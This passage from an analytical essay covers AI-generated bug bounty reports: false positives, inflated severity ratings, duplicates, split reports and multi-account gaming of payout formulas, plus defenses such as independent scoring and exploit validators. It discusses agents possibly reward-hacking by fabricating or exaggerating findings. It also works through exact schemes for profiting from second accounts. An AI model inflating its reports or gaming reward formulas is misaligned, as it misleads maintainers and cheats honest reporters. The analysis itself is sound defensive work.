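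Weaker models are still easy to get and cost almost nothing to run. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested three open models on a local server, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and described their accuracy as disastrously low. A careless reporter may well use one of these.

The wording of the prompt can also affect how many findings a model reports. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) ran six models on four WordPress plugins, each with a known flaw, and got 360 reports containing over 1,600 findings. For half the models, the longest lists came from a prompt that said little more than "Find vuln." Claude Opus 4.6 once produced 48 findings in a single report, which Neef and colleagues think hallucination could explain. They checked only whether each report contained the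 known flaw, so they give no overall error rate. None of the 90 reports on one plugin, however long, identified its known XSS flaw.

The most recent evidence from curl shows how much an error rate depends on what counts as an error. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. As Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports, the maintainers' verdicts were:

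| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the scanner's findings, 89% were not vulnerabilities, a slightly worse rate than Claude Code's in Semgrep's 2025 test, but only 9% were not real problems in the code at all. Stenberg adds that curl had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, which raises the 89% figure.

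The one completely wrong finding recommended replacing curl's correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability the finding described. Older tools make this kind of mistake too. Gooding relays the case of urllib3, a Python library whose maintainers received a report because a scanner had found SSLv2, an obsolete encryption protocol, in code that disabled it.

### Why an accurate test can be wrong nearly every time

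Dolan-Gavitt explains these false alarms statistically. If only one case in 10,000 is real, even a test that is right 99% of the time, on real and harmless cases alike, will produce mostly false alarms. Among a million cases, 100 are real, and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless cases, which is 9,999. Just under 1% of the 10,098 alarms are therefore correct.

More generally, let π be the share of cases that are real, s the share of real cases that the test flags, and f the share of harmless cases that it flags. Then

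P(real | flagged) = s·π / (s·π + f·(1 − π)).

Semgrep's "false positive rate" of 86% is the share of alarms that were wrong, which is 1 minus this probability. f is a different quantity and must have been tiny, because most of the code in those applications raised no alarm.

When π is very small, precision depends almost entirely on f, the share of harmless cases that the test flags. If one case in 10,000 is real, half of the alarms can be correct only if the test flags no more than about one in 10,000 harmless cases. Matching Opus 4.8's 71% precision at its 12.6% detection rate would require an f of about one in 200,000. An easy way to avoid false alarms is to report only the clearest cases, which helps explain why precise detectors tend to miss so many real ones.

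The figure of one in 10,000 comes from a medical example in the talk, not from a count of software flaws. π has no single true value because it depends on whether a "case" means a line, a function or a whole program, and on how thoroughly others have already searched. A neglected plugin will have a higher π than curl. Each fix also lowers π a little, so an unchanged agent's reports will be wrong more often as its target improves. The formula applies equally to the people who forwarded scanner output, who had a small π and a tool with a fairly large f.

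Second opinions should help a great deal if their errors are independent. When a second 99% accurate test confirms an alarm from the first, the chance that the flaw is real rises from 1% to about 50%. A third positive test raises it to 99%, and ten would leave practically no doubt. Ten reviewers confirmed Agarwal's nonexistent oracle, but they shared a model family and the same mistaken assumption, so their errors weren't independent. Agarwal cites research in which pairs of different language models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong.

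Agarwal's own filter eventually rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidate flaws before disclosure. This is one experienced operator's rejection rate, and it doesn't measure how many of the candidates were false. In one case, the reviewing agents unanimously rejected a flaw that later turned out to be real.

### Plausible text and the readers who accept it

The record of human bug bounty fraud suggests that an agent that earns its reward by persuading a reader will produce persuasive reports, and that the false ones will succeed most often where the reader can't check them.

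Models can almost certainly write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist, but it is much less clear that a reward makes them do it. The agents in Semgrep's 2025 test were wrong more than 80% of the time, even though nobody paid them for each finding or trained them on the reviewers' verdicts. Their errors look more like ordinary mistakes than reward hacking. A proper test would train an agent on the verdicts of triagers who only read reports, then count its fabrications before and after training. The firms that Bugcrowd suspected of using triage verdicts as training signals may have run something close to this experiment, but Bugcrowd's account gives no results.

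The part of the prediction about inexpert readers rests mostly on the beg bounties, which targeted businesses without security staff, and on Sintonen's allegation. Gooding also quotes an engineer at Open Collective, a funding platform, whose inbox was flooded with AI-written reports but whose technical reviewers filtered them out. All of this fits the prediction. To test it directly, researchers could send the same false reports to expert and inexpert programmes and compare how many each paid for.

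Curl's experience in 2026 is evidence against any simple claim that AI agents fabricate findings. In October, Stenberg wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, even though AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports received in recent months. Many reports now come with a working proof of concept. The end of curl's bounty can't fully explain the change, because other projects saw the same improvement. It seems likely that much of the earlier fabrication came from careless people using weak models, and that better models reduced it without any change in the reward.

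The errors that remain at curl are mostly about whether a real bug is a vulnerability. That was the dispute over most of OSS-Scanner's findings. A proof of concept can't settle it, because the answer depends on how people use curl. A persuasive description can still make a harmless bug sound dangerous.

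## Inflated severity

Exaggerating a real flaw is safer for a reporter than inventing one, because the triager will find that the flaw exists. It can also pay well, since many programmes set the bounty by severity and the reporter usually proposes the rating. Curl's old programme paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), Stenberg called the top award a pipe dream and said "that's why every report is labeled critical".

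Overclaiming usually costs the reporter nothing. If someone labels a low-severity flaw as high, the worst likely outcome is that the triager corrects the label and pays the lower rate. With a chance q that the label survives, the expected gain is

q·(b_high − b_low).

Walshe and Simpson found average awards of $2,610 and $225. At those averages, a one-in-ten chance of getting the higher award instead of the lower one adds about $239 to the expected payment, more than doubling it. HackerOne's list of outcomes includes no penalty for a rating that turns out too high.

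### How the inputs change the score

A CVSS 3.1 score depends on eight judgments. Four describe how hard the attack is: where the attacker must be, whether the attack needs special conditions, what kind of account it requires, and whether a victim has to do something. Three describe the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, each rated none, low or high. The last, scope, records whether the attack reaches anything outside the security authority that governs the vulnerable component. A flaw that lets someone break out of a virtual machine and control the host computer changes scope.

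Suppose the online shop has an export page that passes its input to the database. An attacker can reach the page over the internet, and needs no special conditions and no help from a victim. When scope is unchanged, the calculation is

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

score = impact + exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

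The harms to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) each score 0.56 if high, 0.22 if low and 0 if none. For this page, attack vector (AV) is 0.85, attack complexity (AC) is 0.77 and user interaction (UI) is 0.85. Privileges required (PR) is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account and 0.27 if the attacker needs an administrator account.

A reporter claims that anyone can use the page to read, alter and delete everything. That claim gives an impact of 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87 and an exploitability of 3.89, for a score of 9.8. But if only administrators can open the page, exploitability falls to 1.23 and the score to 7.2. If those administrators can only read a few suppliers' names there, impact falls to 1.41 and the score to 2.7.

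Claiming a change of scope brings in a steeper formula. The table gives the results, with Walshe and Simpson's average award for each severity:

| Account needed | Harm | Scope | Score | Severity | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full | Unchanged | 9.8 | Critical | $7,924 |
| Administrator | Full | Changed | 9.1 | Critical | $7,924 |
| Administrator | Full | Unchanged | 7.2 | High | $2,610 |
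| None | Small leak | Unchanged | 5.3 | Medium | $786 |
| Administrator | Small leak | Changed | 4.1 | Medium | $786 |
| Administrator | Small leak | Unchanged | 2.7 | Low | $225 |

The average award rises 35-fold from the bottom row to the top, although the faulty code is the same. A triager can check the account requirement by logging out and trying the attack again. Harm is harder to check because it depends on what the database holds. Scope is easy to get wrong even in good faith. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) cites the CVSS specification's example of a flaw in Microsoft Word that compromises all of a computer's system files. The damage is severe, but scope is unchanged because Word and those files fall under the same authority.

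### What open-source maintainers report

For *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review...*, Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024) surveyed and interviewed maintainers, the people who receive such claims. They recruited mainly from projects on huntr, a platform that then paid bounties for flaws in open-source software. First, 51 maintainers listed the benefits and difficulties of reviewing reports. Then 90 maintainers, about a fifth of them probably from the first group, rated the importance of each item, and 17 gave interviews.

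Maintainers ranked overstated severity fourth among 12 challenges, behind reporters caring more about money or CVEs than security (CVEs are entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities), pressure to review quickly, and difficulty testing fixes. Ayala and colleagues turned the ratings into a worth π for each challenge, so that the chance of a maintainer ranking challenge j above challenge k is π_j / (π_j + π_k). Overstated severity has a worth of 0.096, spam and low-quality reports 0.094, and duplicates 0.043. A maintainer would rank overstated severity above duplicates about 69% of the time, but above spam and low-quality reports only about 51% of the time.

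In the interviews, 11 of the 17 maintainers said they had received reports with overstated severity, and seven mentioned attacks that assumed the attacker was already an administrator. One described reporters who would "check off all the maximums" to see whether it worked. But six thought reporters' ratings were accurate or close enough.

The interviewees had all used huntr, which paid the bounties itself, so calling a flaw minor saved them no money. They may have had other reasons to play flaws down. Seven of them talked about "software ego", a maintainer's pride in the project, and most had no security background.

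### A 9.8 that became a 3.3

Official scores can be inflated without anyone lying. In July 2019, a reporter told the curl project about a bug in the option that sets how long curl waits before retrying a failed transfer. Curl multiplied the number of seconds by 1,000, so an absurdly large number overflowed and curl retried much too soon. Stenberg decided that this was not a security problem, and the project fixed it as an ordinary bug that September. He tells the story in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023).

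Four years later, someone the curl project could not identify had the bug added to the catalogue as CVE-2020-19909. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, rated its severity 9.8 out of 10. Its analysts had assumed that an attacker could exploit the bug over the network without an account and do full damage, as in the top row of the table. When Stenberg objected, the NVD replied that the entry contained very little information and that its policy in such cases is to assume the worst.

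The NVD then changed five of the eight inputs. In the revised version, the attacker needs local access and a basic account, and can cause only a small loss of availability, which gives a score of 3.3. According to *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023), Stenberg considered even that too high for something that wasn't a vulnerability, but MITRE, which maintains the catalogue, refused to withdraw the entry.

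There is no sign that anyone earned a bounty from this, but it suggests an easy way to earn one. If the scorer assumes the worst about missing details, a reporter can raise the severity score by leaving out that the attack needs an administrator's account, without making a false claim about it.

### How language models score

Language models also often overrate severity. Feng and colleagues tested eight models on 240 huntr reports for which the reporter and the software's maintainers had agreed on a CVSS score. The best combination of model and prompt assigned the right severity to 49.6% of the reports, while answering "medium" every time would have been right for 39.2%. Every combination rated at least 45% of the reports too high, and one overrated 91%. When the prompt included an example report, no model rated more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws as low.

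In the cases that Feng and colleagues examined closely, the models often treated possible harm as proven. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, and said the attacker could, for instance, plant a login key. The agreed score included no loss of confidentiality, but every model that gave a usable rating scored that loss as high. The models also mistook severe damage for a change of scope, and all of them got the Word example wrong. When a report left something out, they tended to assume the worst plausible answer, as the NVD did with curl.

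These were older models such as GPT-4o, but the newer Claude Opus 5.5 made one of the same mistakes. It read a report that a website let users change their email address without entering a password. The model reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, and scored the flaw 6.1. The reporter had not claimed that a takeover was possible, and the NVD's score was 3.5. The score on huntr was 8.1 because it also counted the takeover. Some of the "correct" answers in the benchmark are therefore probably inflated.

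Anthropic has published results for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it used to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical:

| Reviewers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
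| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not real | 165 | 9.4% |

Overrated flaws were three times as common as false ones. A month earlier, Anthropic had said that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in around 90% of 198 reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*. The result from the larger sample was much worse, even though its test was easier for real flaws, since a finding could move between high and critical and still count as confirmed.

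Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* compares the model's severity ratings for 27 published flaws with later ratings, using figures compiled by Echo, a software security vendor. The model had overrated 13 flaws and underrated one. The reasons for two of the corrections would be familiar to the maintainers in the huntr study. The model rated a flaw in Temporal, a system for running workflows, as critical, but Temporal's maintainers gave it 2.3 because the attacker must already hold a privileged internal credential. The model also rated a flaw in the storage system MinIO as critical, although the attack requires the system's root credential and gives only read access.

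Maintainers reached similar verdicts on a larger set of findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the model rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings.

Selection explains part of this gap. According to its disclosure dashboard (2026), Anthropic gives priority to reporting critical and high-severity findings. A flaw that the model wrongly rated low would rarely reach a maintainer, so most known errors are overestimates. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling reports in proportion to their severity, and the models still tended to overestimate severity.

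### Habit, instruction and reward

The models in the study by Feng and colleagues were rating other people's reports and had nothing to gain from a high score, so their tendency to overrate severity looks more like a learned bias than reward hacking. They may have learned it from bounty reports, whose writers are paid more for higher severity, and from official records scored on worst-case assumptions. Even *VLAI* (2025), a much simpler classifier that matched the later official severity about 85% of the time, slightly overpredicted when it was wrong. The paper describes overprediction as the safer mistake. That is reasonable for a defender deciding what to examine first, but a programme that used such ratings to set payouts would overpay.

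Reporters can also ask a model to exaggerate a flaw, and Stenberg says it will make the flaw "sound really horrible". In its prompt for a search of the FreeBSD operating system, Anthropic asked for exploits "so we can submit the highest severity ones", though this required the model to provide proof.

YesWeHack, another bounty platform, warns that an assistant can inflate the impact even without such a request. *Write triager-grade Bug Bounty reports with Claude Code* (pwnii, 2026) describes a plugin that YesWeHack built to prevent this. In one test, the plugin caught a draft that claimed a "mass data breach" when its evidence showed one user reading one other account. But YesWeHack chose flawed drafts for the test, so it doesn't show how often assistants write them.

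An operator can also get an inflated rating from a model that doesn't tend to overrate severity, by running it several times and submitting the highest rating. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the same prompt produced different severity rankings on different runs. If a model rates a flaw critical in 20% of runs, ten runs have an 89% chance of producing at least one critical rating.

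Researchers could test whether an agent inflates severity out of habit or for the reward by having it rate the same flaws under two payment rules, one flat and one based on the severity it claims. Its ratings would stay the same if the inflation were a habit, but would rise under the second rule if the agent were responding to the reward. In that case, its scores might also cluster just above 7.0 and 9.0, where the payment jumps. The existing measurements didn't vary the reward, so they can't show how much worse the inflation would get if someone trained a model on bounties.

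### Independent scoring and its bias

The programme can defend against this by ignoring the reporter's rating and scoring the flaw itself from a fixed rubric. This defense fails if an AI triager copies the reporter's severity rating. It also fails if the triager accepts the reporter's account of each rubric input without checking it, because the reporter can exaggerate the inputs as easily as the total.

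Feng and colleagues tried a form that separates what an attacker gains, what the proof of concept showed, and what the reporter says could follow. Only the first two count towards the score. On the email flaw, the form lowered Opus 5.5's score from 6.1 to 4.2. An earlier version, which included a statement that the reporter hadn't claimed a takeover, lowered it to 2.4. Whoever fills in the form can therefore still influence the score a lot. Feng and colleagues also tested the form on only four reports.

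The programme can at least calculate the severity score from its inputs instead of relying on a model to do so. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), untrained small models wrote a score that matched their own inputs only 3.4% of the time. Calculating the severity from those inputs raised accuracy from 20.8% to 43.5%, but it didn't change the underlying judgments, and the numerical scores moved further from the official ones. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, found that combining several models' answers helped only slightly because the models misjudged many of the same flaws.

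Scoring only what the reporter demonstrated can understate a flaw's severity. In the file-overwriting case, a smaller model using the form gave the flaw 4.0 because the proof had merely created a file. A careful reporter who stops at a harmless demonstration would lose money under such a rule. A fairer rubric would score the ability the attacker gains, and ask for further proof where that ability is in doubt. Proof can raise a score as well as lower it. Anthropic's account of the FreeBSD search describes an overflow that looked unexploitable in the source code until the model wrote a working exploit.

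Reporters, in turn, complain that programmes downgrade flaws to save money. Ayala and colleagues cite earlier research in which bounty hunters described downgraded severity as particularly hard to deal with. Programmes do have a motive to downgrade, since the same company often sets the severity and pays the bounty. At Walshe and Simpson's averages, changing a critical flaw to high saves the programme $5,314.

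Companies sometimes rate their own flaws too low. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HashiCorp Inc* (2025) lists a flaw that HashiCorp, a software company, said required high privileges to exploit, while the NVD's analyst found that it required none. That difference alone raises the flaw by a whole severity band. But NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Mattermost, Inc* (2026) lists a flaw that Mattermost, which makes messaging software, rated more severely on one input than the NVD's analyst did. Mattermost said the attack needed no action from a victim, while the analyst found that it did. These are single entries in public records, not bounty decisions, and they don't establish a general bias either way.

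Using an outside scorer with no stake in the payment would answer both complaints. In the MinIO case, an outside security firm rated the flaw high, between the model's "critical" and the maintainers' "medium". But such scorers are becoming harder to find. According to flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*, NIST announced in April 2026 that the NVD would analyse only priority entries, such as flaws in critical software. A programme that scores its own flaws can still publish the eight inputs to each score, with a reason for each input, so that a reporter can challenge a specific judgment.

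The human record and the models' habits both suggest that agents will overstate severity wherever the reporter's label affects the reward, whether that reward is a bounty or a training signal. They should overstate it much less where the reward depends on what they demonstrate. For example, Xiaomi's training scorer checks only whether a crash matches the recorded one, so the model gains nothing by calling the crash critical.

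## Duplicate, split and multiple-account reports

Besides exaggerating a flaw, a reporter can try to collect more than one reward for it by resubmitting it when the programme already knows about it, splitting it across several reports, or reporting it through several accounts. Triagers often can't tell these abuses from honest duplicates, which arise when two people independently find the same flaw.

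### Honest duplicates

Duplicates were common long before AI agents. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues, 2021) puts them at 30–40% of bug bounty submissions and attributes them to competition between researchers. Paying only for the first report adds to the wasted work. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (O'Hare and Shepherd, 2020) describes a hacker who rushes to submit a report without essential details. While the company asks for those details, another hacker sends a full report of the same flaw, which counts as the duplicate even though it is more complete.

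XBOW has published unusually detailed figures for an AI reporter. Its agent hunted for flaws on HackerOne and reached first place on the US leaderboard in 2025. It then came first worldwide for the second quarter, according to Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives these outcomes for nearly 1,060 reports:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged (accepted but not yet fixed) | 303 |
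| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| No verdict yet | 158 |

Duplicates made up about 20% of all XBOW's reports, which looks better than the older figure of 30–40%. Leaving out the reports without a verdict raises the share to 23%. If the duplicates all matched valid reports, they made up 32% of the real flaws the agent reported. XBOW's claim that programme owners confirmed every submission doesn't fit its own count of 245 informative and "not applicable" reports, though it says that many of the informative ones fell under programme-specific exclusions. XBOW's staff also reviewed each report before sending it, so these figures reflect human screening as well as the agent's work.

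XBOW probably had little competition from other copies of its agent, but many people now run the same public models on the same code. Lee reports higher duplication in programmes that cover open-source repositories, because several researchers scan them with AI tools, but gives no figure.

Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps to handle security reports for the Linux kernel. Tarreau says reports rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years, and that most are now correct. Every day he also sees different people report the same bug, which "never happened before". Greg KH (2026), another kernel maintainer, says in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that separate groups report the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix. The kernel's security list pays no bounties, so the senders have no financial reason to file copies.

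These are impressions, and nobody has published a duplicate rate for the kernel. Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026) comes a little closer to one. Its author, a maintainer, triages 20–40 reports a week, almost all AI-written, and usually sees "3-5 duplicates". Duplicates make up 8–25% of the reports if that figure is per week, and most of them if it is per flaw.

Copies of one model can produce this pattern without any contact between their operators. Let pᵢ be the probability that a reporter finds flaw i. If two reporters have the same probabilities and search independently, the expected number of flaws that both find is

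Σ pᵢ².

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each person has a 10% chance of finding each one. A person finds ten on average, and two people have about one in common. Now suppose every copy of an agent has a 90% chance of finding each of the same ten flaws, and a 1-in-90 chance of finding each of the other 90. A copy also finds ten on average, but two copies have about eight in common. Twenty people would send about 200 reports covering about 88 flaws, so 56% would be duplicates. Twenty copies of the agent would send as many reports but cover only about 28 flaws, so 86% would be duplicates.

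The operators would still have no reason to stop. If only the first report earns a bounty, each operator can expect 1.4 bounties, worth $315 at the average low-severity award of $225. That is far more than the $20 cost of a run like those in *RECEIPT*.

### Resubmitting and squatting

Platform rules distinguish duplicates that the reporter could have foreseen from other duplicates. HackerOne gives two reputation points for a duplicate of a resolved report that wasn't yet public, but deducts five if the original was public. Immunefi, a bounty platform for blockchain software, forbids reporting a bug that is already public. Bugcrowd's *Platform Behavior Standards* lists "duplicate abuse", which means trying to game the platform with large numbers of duplicates, including duplicates of one's own reports. None of these rules includes case counts, so the evidence on how often people submit such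 duplicates is only anecdotal.

Resubmitting an old report should normally fail because the company already has the original, but old flaws sometimes return. HackerOne's *Agentic Duplicate Detection* describes an AI system that compares each new report with a programme's history. If the matching report was resolved some time ago, the system recommends investigating, since the fix may have been incomplete or a later change may have undone it. An agent could therefore test an archive of published reports against the current software. This would be useful if the agent submitted only the attacks that still worked, but submitting them all would waste triagers' time.

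A reporter can also claim a flaw before anyone has properly found it. Bugcrowd forbids using automation to "squat" on common types of finding when a programme launches. A squatter files a vague claim without showing impact, hoping that a later, properly tested report will count as the duplicate. Agents are well suited to this because they can file within minutes of a launch. Bugcrowd requires reporters to demonstrate impact when they submit, which removes the advantage of filing early without proof.

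### Splitting one flaw

Suppose the online shop displays reviews, customer questions and seller profiles through the same function, which fails to remove scripts. A reporter could describe this in one report or send three, one for each page. At the average medium-severity award of $786, three bounties would total $2,358.

An extra report, like an invented one, is worth sending if the bounty times the chance of success exceeds the cost of writing it. Success here means the triager doesn't merge it with the first report. A person whose report costs $50 of time loses money on average by splitting once the chance of a merge exceeds about 94%. If a language model writes the report for ten cents, an operator still profits when triagers merge 99.9% of the extras. HackerOne imposes no reputation penalty for duplicates of one's own reports. This rule lets programmes merge related reports without punishing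 an honest sender, but it also means that a failed attempt at splitting doesn't hurt the sender's reputation.

Platforms have different rules for what counts as a duplicate, so splitting isn't always abuse. HackerOne's duplicate guidance treats SQL injections, which let an attacker alter database commands, as separate if they affect different endpoints (the addresses where an application accepts requests), even if they share a root cause. Intigriti generally counts reports with the same root cause in the code as duplicates, unless they need separate fixes. The shop might therefore owe three bounties under HackerOne's guidance, but it would owe only one under Intigriti's if repairing the shared function fixed all three pages.

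The evidence that people split flaws to earn more is weaker than the evidence for duplicates. The rules anticipate splitting, but they don't give figures or named cases. There is no documented case of an agent splitting flaws for a reward either. XBOW's software instead compared the text and screenshots of websites to group clones and test versions, so that the agent wouldn't waste effort on them. An operator who wanted to split could use the same software to find every place to file a copy.

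Agents will probably learn to split one bug into several reports wherever a scorer counts accepted reports and can't reliably merge those about the same bug. Splitting gains them nothing in a task like Xiaomi's, which rewards triggering one specified bug.

### Reporting through several accounts

HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* forbids using several accounts to escape a sanction, mislead others, gain an unfair advantage or get around limits on trial reports. The usual penalties start with a warning and reach a permanent ban at the fifth offence. Someone who opens a new account to get around a ban loses that account immediately.

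Bugcrowd has the best-documented case. It traced thin reports from several accounts to firms that appeared to be training AI systems, and later described reporters who used new or rotating accounts to evade enforcement and spread out their submissions. It did not publish the firms' names or the number of accounts. The evidence is stronger than an anecdote because Bugcrowd can compare account records, but outsiders can't check it.

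These reporters' extra accounts gave them more submissions, a clean record or more verdicts to train on. Bugcrowd doesn't describe them as collecting the same bounty twice, which would fail when only the first report earns money. A firm can also learn from verdicts without hiding it. XBOW said that its time on HackerOne let it "collect traces to reinforce our models".

An operator can run many accounts from one pipeline and have a language model write each account's reports in a different style. This is the operator's fraud rather than the agent's, unless the agent opens the accounts on its own initiative. Identity checks directly address the use of multiple accounts, but they identify the person behind an account, not the model.

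### When a second account earns more

Code4rena runs time-limited competitions in which participants examine a blockchain project's code and share a prize pot. A high-severity flaw is worth up to 10 points and a medium one up to 3, and each participant's points determine their part of the pot. When several people report the same flaw, they all receive something. Under the platform's original formula, each of n identical reports earned a share proportional to

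f(n) = 0.9^(n−1) / n.

Dividing by n splits the points among the reports, and the factor 0.9^(n−1) reduces the total as more reports arrive. Code4rena added that factor to discourage Sybil attacks, in which one participant poses as several. According to Code4rena's *Judging criteria*, several submissions from one participant count as one, so a cheat needs extra accounts. A cheat whose accounts submit k of the n reports receives k·f(n).

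The pseudonymous researcher Drastic Watermelon (2025), in *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math*, noticed that the deterrent works only when nobody else has found the flaw. A lone finder who files twice gets 2 × 0.9/2 = 0.9 instead of 1.0. With one honest rival, the finder would get 0.9/2 = 0.45 for a single report, but 2 × 0.81/3 = 0.54 for two. Code4rena's *Awarding* now uses 0.85 in place of 0.9, which reduces the gain without removing it:

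| Factor | Honest rivals | One account | Two accounts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | −10% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.54 | +20% |
| 0.85 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 | −15% |
| 0.85 | 1 | 0.425 | 0.482 | +13% |

A finder who reports the same flaw from a second account gains at the expense of the other person who found it. In a $100,000 pot where all the other findings together earn nine shares, the 0.9 formula gives two honest finders of the same flaw $4,545 each. If one of them also reports it from a second account, that person's total rises to $5,505 and the other's payment falls to $2,752.

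A cheat usually doesn't know whether a rival exists. With at most one rival, a second account is worthwhile only if the chance of a rival exceeds 53% under the 0.9 formula, or 73% under the 0.85 formula. Drastic Watermelon considered this uncertainty the biggest obstacle to the scheme.

The obstacle may be much smaller for AI agents. An operator can run a public model on the code 20 times from scratch. If 18 runs find the same flaw, other people using that model have probably found it too, and filing again from a second account would probably pay off. If only one run finds it, the operator would do better to file once. Nobody has documented an operator doing this, but it requires only cheap computing and copies of a model that tend to find the same flaws.

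Judges sometimes reveal how many reports a flaw has through live judging, in which they classify reports while the competition is still open. A participant who learns that a high-severity flaw has three reports, including their own, can submit two more from other accounts and raise their total score from 2.7 points to 3.9 under the old formula. Drastic Watermelon expected judges to recognise a shared writing style, and AI-text detectors to catch anyone who used a language model to disguise it. Such detectors are of little use once honest participants also write with AI.

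Other platforms have made mistakes with similar rules. HackenProof's *[CA] Bounty Distribution Rules* keeps the factor of 0.9 and states that extra accounts don't bring in more money. Its worked example divides by the number of reporters a second time, which makes the rule harsher. In the example, one of two people who reported the same flaw would lose money by adding an account, dropping from $5,233 to about $4,675. But one of three people who reported another flaw would gain, going from $2,093 to about $2,233.

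The formula in Cantina's rules gives each account a finding's full points divided by 1 + 0.8(n − 1), where n is the number of accounts that report it. Under that formula, even the only finder of a 10-point bug would gain by reporting it again from a second account, because the two accounts would earn 11.1 points in total. The printed formula is probably an error, since Cantina's own examples match Code4rena's old formula instead.

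A platform could simply make the reduction steeper. With r honest rivals and a factor of a, a second account raises the finder's points when

2a(r + 1)/(r + 2) > 1.

With one rival, that means any factor above 0.75. Removing the gain in points for any number of rivals would require a factor of 0.5 or lower. At 0.5, two honest finders would each get 0.25 instead of 0.45, a heavy penalty for finding the same flaw.

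Paying only the first report avoids this problem, because the finder receives one bounty however many accounts they use. But unlike a shared pot, it encourages finders to race to file before checking their reports. Both rules have drawbacks for a programme flooded by copies of the same agent, since paying the first report rewards the fastest copy and sharing the pot rewards whoever controls the most accounts.

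### Grouping reports and checking before submission

Grouping reports by root cause removes most of the profit from splitting a flaw, provided the triager can identify the cause, which is often difficult without the source code. HackerOne's detector compares reports' wording, meaning, endpoints, parameters, attack methods and apparent cause. It should catch most reworded copies, because the endpoint stays the same even if a language model rewrites every sentence. Reports that split one flaw list different endpoints, so HackerOne's guidance treats them as separate.

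Grouping reports by patch is harder to game. Intigriti advises companies to ask whether the fix for the first report would also have fixed the other. A programme can test this by confirming that the other report's proof of concept works on the old version, then applying the first patch and running the proof again. If the attack no longer works, the reports belong together, regardless of their wording or who sent them.

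The result still depends on how the developers write the patch. The three reports count as one flaw if the developers repair the shop's shared function, but as three if they add a separate filter to each page. A company could also disable the whole feature, which would merge unrelated flaws and save it some bounties. Reporters want their money promptly, but the test can't be applied until there is a patch. It is therefore better suited to settling payments than to sorting reports when they first arrive.

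Wrongly merging reports as duplicates mainly hurts honest reporters, who need a way to challenge the decision. HackerOne lets a reporter view the original report. Rao explains in *My finding was marked Duplicate and I disagree* that Cantina doesn't, but asks for new proof of a different root cause or attack path. Such a difference is hard to prove without seeing the original report.

Neither method of grouping shows whether two accounts belong to different people. When rewards come from a shared pool, a cheat with two accounts still gets two shares, even if the grouping is perfect. Only a change to the payment formula or a reliable identity check can remove the extra share.

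A check before submission could keep many honest duplicates from reaching triagers. Immunefi offers a review that rates a draft's duplicate risk, proof and claimed impact, and reporters can use it as often as they like without risking their reputation. In the example with 20 copies of an agent, a perfect check could stop up to 172 of the 200 reports. In practice, a check would miss duplicates that arrive together. This often happens with AI-found kernel bugs, according to Tarreau (2026) in *Documentation*.

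Unlimited tries also make the check useful to cheats. If the rating draws on unpublished reports, an operator can use it to find out what rivals have already submitted. Someone splitting a flaw can rewrite each part until the system rates its duplicate risk as low. A programme could limit this by allowing one check per finding and treating the checked draft as the submission, but reporters could then no longer use the check to improve a weak draft before submitting it.

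The kernel's maintainers have taken a different approach. Under Tarreau's text, reporters are to treat any bug found with AI help as public, but keep the code that reproduces it private. According to Adventures in Nodeland, Linus Torvalds, the kernel's lead developer, argues that a private list makes duplication worse because reporters can't see each other's submissions. If reports are public, an agent can search for an existing one before it files. This approach would be harder to use in a bounty programme, because an open list of unfixed flaws would also help attackers.

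## Checks that run the exploit

Invented and exaggerated reports work by persuading their readers. A programme can remove most of that advantage by ignoring the prose and using a validator, a program that tests a claimed flaw by running or replaying the proof that comes with it. Evilginx's report to curl would have failed such a test however professional it looked, because the crash it described would not have happened.

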